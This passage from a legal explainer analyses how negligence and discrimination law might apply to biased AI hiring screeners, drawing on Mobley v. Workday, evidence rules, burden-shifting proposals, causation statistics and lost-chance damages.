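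The plaintiffs also could not get the raw data from Workday. They wanted records of the people who had applied to Workday's customers, but a company has to produce only what it possesses or controls. Under Workday's contracts, the customers own this data and can go to court to stop its disclosure. Judge Beeler found that Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it, so she encouraged the parties to work together on a solution.

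The plaintiffs won access to demographic reports on Workday's workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the reports could help show what the company knew about possible disparities. They are indirect evidence because they leave out the applicants Workday rejected.

District Judge Rita Lin upheld the order on June 24, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". That standard is deferential, and the decision does not bind other courts. Houston Harbaugh expects a company to lose the privilege if it tests for routine compliance and brings in lawyers only after a complaint. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts *Mobley* with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which the court refused to protect a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs because it was a business document and lawyers had done little to create it.

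### Relying on a privileged test

The privilege is less useful to a defendant in a negligence case. A company fighting a disparate-impact claim can attack the plaintiff's statistics without showing that it was careful. In a negligence case, the main issue is whether the developer was careful, and its own tests may be its best evidence.

A developer generally cannot use a test to defend itself and keep the details secret. In *Chevron v. Pennzoil* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that a company could not defend its conduct by citing its lawyers' advice while withholding that advice. If the developer of a screener told a jury that it had tested the model and found no meaningful gap, the plaintiff could ask for the data and code behind that claim. The developer also could not disclose only its three best tests out of ten. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a party that deliberately discloses privileged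 material may also have to disclose its other material on the same subject, if fairness requires the two to be considered together.

The developer could instead withhold everything as privileged. Federal courts usually do not let jurors hold a privilege claim against a defendant, but the jurors would then hear the plaintiff's evidence of a disparity and nothing from the developer about whether it had looked for one.

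Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance. The compliance tests would be open to discovery, but the company could also show them to a jury. A negligence defendant has another reason to want ordinary engineering tests. Under the conditions that protected Workday's tests, the engineers who could correct the model may never see the results, which would make the tests less useful as a precaution. A lawyer can tell the engineers to remove a feature, but a jury might then see the removal without learning why.

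### Experts and later fixes

Jurors cannot judge a model's error rates without help, so both sides would call experts. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a judge has to exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has expressly required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

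A weak expert can lose the whole case. In *EEOC v. Freeman* (2015), the agency claimed that an events company's credit and criminal record checks had a disparate impact on Black and male applicants. Its expert had left out relevant data and made many errors, so the trial judge excluded his analysis, and the agency lost without a trial. Plaintiffs can therefore take only limited comfort from Judge Beeler's remark in *Mobley*, quoted by CDF Labor Law, that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value." She was deciding whether the plaintiffs could ask for the data, which requires much less than proving a case with it.

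An expert who proposes a fairer model must also show that the developer could have built it with the data available before release.

If a screener rejects a woman in March and the developer removes its proxy features in June, jurors might take the fix as an admission that the earlier version was careless. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents this by excluding evidence of measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely, if the plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule's main purpose is to avoid discouraging repairs. Most states have a similar rule.

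The rule has several gaps that matter for software:

- **Later victims.** The rule covers only measures that came after the plaintiff's injury. If the old version rejected another woman in September because her employer had not installed the update, she could use the June fix as evidence.
- **Feasibility.** If the developer testified that removing the features would have ruined the screener's accuracy, the first woman could use the fix to contradict it. The developer can avoid this by conceding that the fix was possible.
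- **Other companies' fixes.** Most federal courts apply the rule only to measures the defendant took. An employer's decision to switch the screener off could be evidence against the developer.
- **Later tests.** In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not cover a stress test that Bell had run after a crash, because a test is not itself a repair. A bias test run after a complaint could be admissible for the same reason.

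### Does liability discourage testing?

If fixes are partly protected but tests are not, a developer might prefer not to test. A test that finds a 1-point gap creates a record of what the developer knew, which the developer could have to hand over.

The usual reply is that courts treat a developer as knowing what a reasonable test would have revealed. This only partly solves the problem, because the plaintiff then has to reconstruct the missing test, using data the developer may never have collected. A developer that expects few plaintiffs to manage this still has an incentive to avoid testing.

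Some companies have asked courts for a separate privilege that would let them withhold their self-critical reviews. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply one to routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), in which an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The court doubted that disclosure would stop companies from holding such reviews, since the reviews help them avoid accidents and lawsuits. This reasoning is persuasive for ships, where accidents are hard to hide, but less so for models that screen applicants, because rejected applicants rarely discover the bias.

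Federal lending law handles this better. A lender can keep certain tests of its own compliance confidential, but only if it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation it finds. It loses the protection if it cites the results in its defence. The privilege is narrow. It covers tests that generate new information, such as sending in fictitious borrowers, but not statistical reviews of existing loan files. Still, it rewards lenders for fixing what they find, whereas the privilege in *Mobley* does not depend on whether Workday corrected anything.

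### Testing a model from outside

Kim and Eisler argue that bias should be easier to prove when a machine makes the decision. An expert can rerun a model, and the model applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas a manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on mood, fatigue or which one came first. Even a language model whose answers vary at random has stable patterns across thousands of answers. A model is also a single process, while a manager's decision mixes stated criteria, unconscious bias and office culture in ways that nobody can separate.

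This helps with a problem that defeated the women in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, who could not connect thousands of managers' decisions to one policy. By contrast, when Judge Lin let the age claims in *Mobley* proceed as a group, she described Workday's system as a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler treat that description as evidence that an algorithm is the kind of specific practice that plaintiffs must identify under discrimination law. But Judge Lin was applying the low standard for notifying other applicants, and Workday now argues that its customers used the software in different ways.

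Few plaintiffs have been able to use these advantages. Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information more than a lack of law. Besides seeing only her own result, an applicant may not know which of several programs rejected her. They propose three reforms:

1. **Testers.** Civil rights groups have long sent people to apply for homes or jobs in order to detect discrimination, and in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) the Supreme Court let such a tester sue under the Fair Housing Act. Fictitious online applicants could do the same work.
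2. **Outcome reports.** Employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms would report their decisions by protected group.
3. **Audit rights.** Regulators could demand a model's overall results for each group, without its source code or trade secrets.

Testers would be the easiest reform to introduce, because researchers already use fictitious profiles. They would help a negligence plaintiff show that a reasonable test was available and that it would have found the bias. But a tester has lost no job, so she could not sue in negligence herself. The proposed outcome reports face a political obstacle, because they are modeled on the yearly workforce report that the EEOC moved to abolish in July 2026.

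### Shifting the burden of proof

Páez would make employers provide the missing information. Under his proposal, a plaintiff would need to show only that the employer took no precautions against bias. To avoid liability, the employer would have to produce evidence of its efforts.

Páez suggests that this evidence could come from "algorithmic transparency reports", an idea he adapts from Max Langenkamp and colleagues. A report would describe a model's purpose, data, uses, and measures of performance and fairness. Páez would add a history of earlier versions, including their risks and what the company did about them. He compares this to early drug trials. When drug companies do not publish failed trials, later researchers underestimate the danger of similar compounds. Hiring companies likewise learn little from abandoned models that were never made public.

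A weakness of the proposal is that an employer could satisfy it with a poor test. If a plaintiff wins by showing there were no precautions, one cheap audit could return the burden to her. Some New York audits used randomly generated scores, so simply having an audit should not count for much. Páez partly anticipates this by asking for experimental evidence and industry standards that go beyond a checklist. He also accepts that treating these cases as negligence would require legislation.

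Ajunwa (2020), in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, goes further and proposes a new Title VII claim that she calls "discrimination per se". An employer that failed to audit its hiring system and correct it for disparate impact would be presumed to have discriminated intentionally, and would have to show that its practice was not discriminatory.

Ajunwa models her proposal on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute can prove carelessness. In *Osborne v. McMasters* (1889), a Minnesota drugstore clerk sold poison without the label that state law required, and the customer drank it and died. The missing label was enough to prove negligence. Ajunwa would pair her proposal with a law that required audits, so that an employer that wilfully skipped one would be in the clerk's position. She also points out that often only the employer can examine its hiring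 system and the results.

Ajunwa answers two objections. The first is that nobody knows when the doctrine would apply. She replies that courts have had to work out the limits of every new doctrine. The second is that audits would burden employers. She replies that employers use these systems to save money and already have to supervise human recruiters.

Inferring intent from carelessness is harder to defend. The clerk's missing label proved that he was negligent, not that he meant to kill anyone. An employer that skips an audit may be lazy or trying to save money without wanting to exclude women, and in *Mobley* Judge Lin held that even knowing about a discriminatory effect does not amount to intent. Whether the employer acted with intent also decides whether it owes compensatory damages under Title VII. A presumption of negligence would fit the facts better, though Title VII has no negligence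 claim for biased hiring.

Páez objects that Ajunwa's proposal goes against a general trend from strict liability towards reasonable care. That criticism is too harsh, because an employer could still rebut the presumption under Ajunwa's proposal, and Páez's own proposal also makes the employer prove its case.

### Which applicants did the bias harm?

Suppose the plaintiff proves that the developer of the screener in the worked example was careless. The screener rejected 36,400 of group B's 40,000 applicants, and without the bias it would have rejected 36,000. The proportion of rejections due to bias is therefore

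**400 ÷ 36,400 ≈ 1.1%**

If a woman can prove only that she belongs to group B and that the screener rejected her, there is about a 99% chance that an unbiased screener would have rejected her too. She loses because she has to show that an unbiased screener would probably have accepted her.

Courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and chemicals. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court held that plaintiffs relying on statistics alone had to show that a morning-sickness drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If the drug raised the risk by less than that, most of the affected children would have had the defects anyway. Applicants rejected by a screener for a competitive job could never meet this test, because a rejection rate of 90% cannot double. Even if the screener had rejected every applicant in group B, only 4,000 of the 40,000 rejections,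 or 10%, would have been due to bias.

Statistics are more useful when the bad outcome should be rare. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses 30% of cancers in Black patients, and a carefully built version would miss 10%. Two-thirds of the missed cancers are then due to the bias, so a Black patient whose cancer the tool missed could show from these figures alone that the careful version would probably have caught it.

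Páez underestimates the difficulty in hiring cases. He argues that if the employer had checked its model, the harm "would probably not have occurred", and he would make the employer prove otherwise. A check would probably have prevented the harm to the 400 people who lost interviews because of the bias, but nobody knows yet who they are. If the developer had to disprove causation for all 36,400 rejected applicants and could not, it would owe $182 million at $5,000 each, for a bias that caused $2 million of harm.

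A narrower shift has support in existing law. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a California motel pool. The motel had no lifeguard and had not posted the warning sign that the law required in that case. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court could similarly shift the burden to a developer whose own carelessness destroyed the evidence, for example by deleting the old model. This would be fairest for applicants whose scores were close to the cut-off, since they are the most likely victims.

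Scores can help even if nobody can run the model again. Suppose the developer kept the scores, and an expert can show that all 400 wrongful rejections were among the 700 group B applicants who just missed the cut-off. The chance that any one of those 700 lost an interview because of bias would be 57%, which is more likely than not.

### Running the applications again

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same applications to a corrected model. The plaintiff's expert would need the stored applications, the version of the screener that assessed them, and the employer's settings at the time. The work would have four steps:

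1. Run the original screener and check that it reproduces the original scores.
2. Build the model that a careful developer would have released.
3. Run that model on the same applications with the same cut-off.
4. List the people whom the original screener rejected and the careful version selects.

The deployed model should be compared with one a careful developer would have built, not with a perfect one. Removing the proxy features and retraining the screener would have prevented 340 of the 400 wrongful rejections. If the jury decides that the developer should have taken those two steps, the other 60 people could not recover damages, because they would have lost interviews to bias even if the developer had been careful.

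Removing a feature usually gives a clear answer for each applicant, but retraining may not, because equally good retrained models can give different results for the same person. The expert could train 100 versions of the model with reasonable care and count how many select each applicant. An applicant has good evidence that she lost an interview because of the carelessness if 80 of the versions select her, but probably not if only 30 do.

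Páez doubted in 2021 that courts would order a company to revise its model to compare outcomes, because of the cost and the number of lawsuits that might follow. Hays and colleagues' experiments showed that retraining a small model costs very little, so cost is now a weak objection for a simple screener, though still a serious one for a large language model. A plaintiff suing over a language model could instead change the name or graduation date on her own application, submit each version many times, and compare the results. That would work only if the developer still had the model that rejected her.

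Access to the applications may be a bigger obstacle. The *Mobley* order lets a vendor refuse to hand over its customers' data, so the plaintiffs may have to demand records from hundreds of employers. If the employers agreed, an independent expert could run both models on the vendor's servers without giving either side the applicants' files.

### Losing a chance

An applicant who proves that she lost an interview still cannot prove that she lost a job. In the example, one interviewee in ten is hired, so she probably would not have got the job, and under the ordinary rule she recovers nothing for it.

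Some courts treat a lost chance as a loss in its own right. In the English contract case of *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager failed to give an actress proper notice of an interview. She was one of 50 finalists competing for 12 engagements, and a jury awarded her £100 although nobody could know whether she would have won one. The worked example valued a lost interview in the same way.

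American courts have mainly accepted this reasoning in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a delayed diagnosis of lung cancer reduced a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, but Washington's Supreme Court let his family's claim proceed. Massachusetts, which adopted the doctrine in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), awards damages in proportion to the lost chance. If the full loss were $1 million, the damages for a fall of 14 percentage points would be $140,000. But the Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical malpractice, and Texas and some other states reject the doctrine. A patient suing the developer of a diagnostic tool would have to persuade a court to extend the doctrine beyond doctors and hospitals.

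The closest employment decisions come from the Seventh Circuit. In *Alexander v. City of Milwaukee* (2007), 17 white male police lieutenants proved intentional discrimination under federal law in promotions to captain. There were far fewer promotions than plaintiffs, so the court said damages should reflect each man's chance of promotion. The case is only an analogy for a negligence claim because the lieutenants had already proved intentional discrimination.

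Lost-chance damages could also help when careful models disagree. Suppose half the careful versions select each of 680 applicants, so that on average 340 of them would have got interviews. None of the 680 can show that she was probably one of the 340, so the developer would pay nothing. Under a lost-chance rule, each would receive $2,500, half the loss from a missed interview. The developer would pay $1.7 million, which equals the harm from 340 missed interviews at $5,000 each.

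The argument is much weaker for everyone in group B. A 1.1% chance of having lost an interview is worth about $55. Paying that to all 36,400 rejected applicants would also add up to the correct $2 million, but 36,000 of them would be compensated for an injury they never suffered, and the 400 victims would receive almost nothing. The nearest precedent is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which the California Supreme Court let a woman seek damages from makers of the drug DES in proportion to their market shares. She knew that the drug had injured her but not who had made it, whereas a rejected applicant does not know whether the bias affected her.

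Selbst sees this as a general weakness of negligence law, which assigns responsibility for individual injuries and has no good way to handle harms visible only in statistics. This criticism fits the position of most rejected applicants, but it applies less to the few hundred whom a second run of the model could identify.

### Recruiters and employers as competing causes

A developer will often argue that someone else caused the rejection. The screener's error made no difference if a recruiter read the application and independently decided against it, but it was still a cause if the recruiter rejected the application because of the low score. The developer would also struggle to argue that the recruiter's decision relieved it of responsibility, because it is foreseeable that people will copy a biased recommendation.

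The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Two supervisors who resented an employee's service in the Army Reserve made hostile reports about him, and a human resources executive fired him after reviewing his file. The Court held that the executive's own judgment did not automatically free the hospital from liability for the supervisors' bias. *Staub* concerned intentional discrimination under a statute protecting military service, but a biased score can influence a recruiter the same way a biased report can.

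Computer logs could settle many of these disputes. Suppose recruiters never opened 300 of the 340 applications that a careful screener would have selected. The developer cannot blame the recruiters' judgment for those rejections. For the other 40, the jury would want to know whether the recruiter saw the score first, how long she spent on the application and what reasons she recorded. The order of events matters just as much in medicine. If a radiologist decides a scan is clear before looking at the tool's result, and the result does not change her mind, the tool's error probably did not harm the patient.

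Employers can also change how a screener works, for example by raising the cut-off. An expert could rerun a rejected application with the careful model, with the developer's recommended cut-off, and with both.

| Careful model alone | Recommended cut-off alone | Both changes | Cause of the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Rejected | Selected | The developer's flawed model |
| Rejected | Selected | Selected | The employer's higher cut-off |
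| Selected | Selected | Selected | Both, since either change would have saved her |
| Rejected | Rejected | Selected | Both, since each was enough to reject her |
| Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Neither |

In the fourth row, each company could say that she would have lost the interview anyway because of the other. Under the Third Restatement, that is no excuse, because each of two sufficient causes counts as a cause of the harm. The employer may have caused the rejection without being negligent, though, since it may have had a good reason to raise the cut-off. If both companies were careless, most states would have the jury divide the fault between them.

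Without the stored applications, the parties have to compare employers. In *Mobley*, Workday contends that applicants had much the same experience with employers that switched on its AI features as with those that did not. This comparison is persuasive only if the two groups of employers were otherwise alike. Large companies with many applicants for each job may be more likely to use the features, and also more likely to reject people even without them. A better test would measure how the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants changed at the same employer after it switched the features on.
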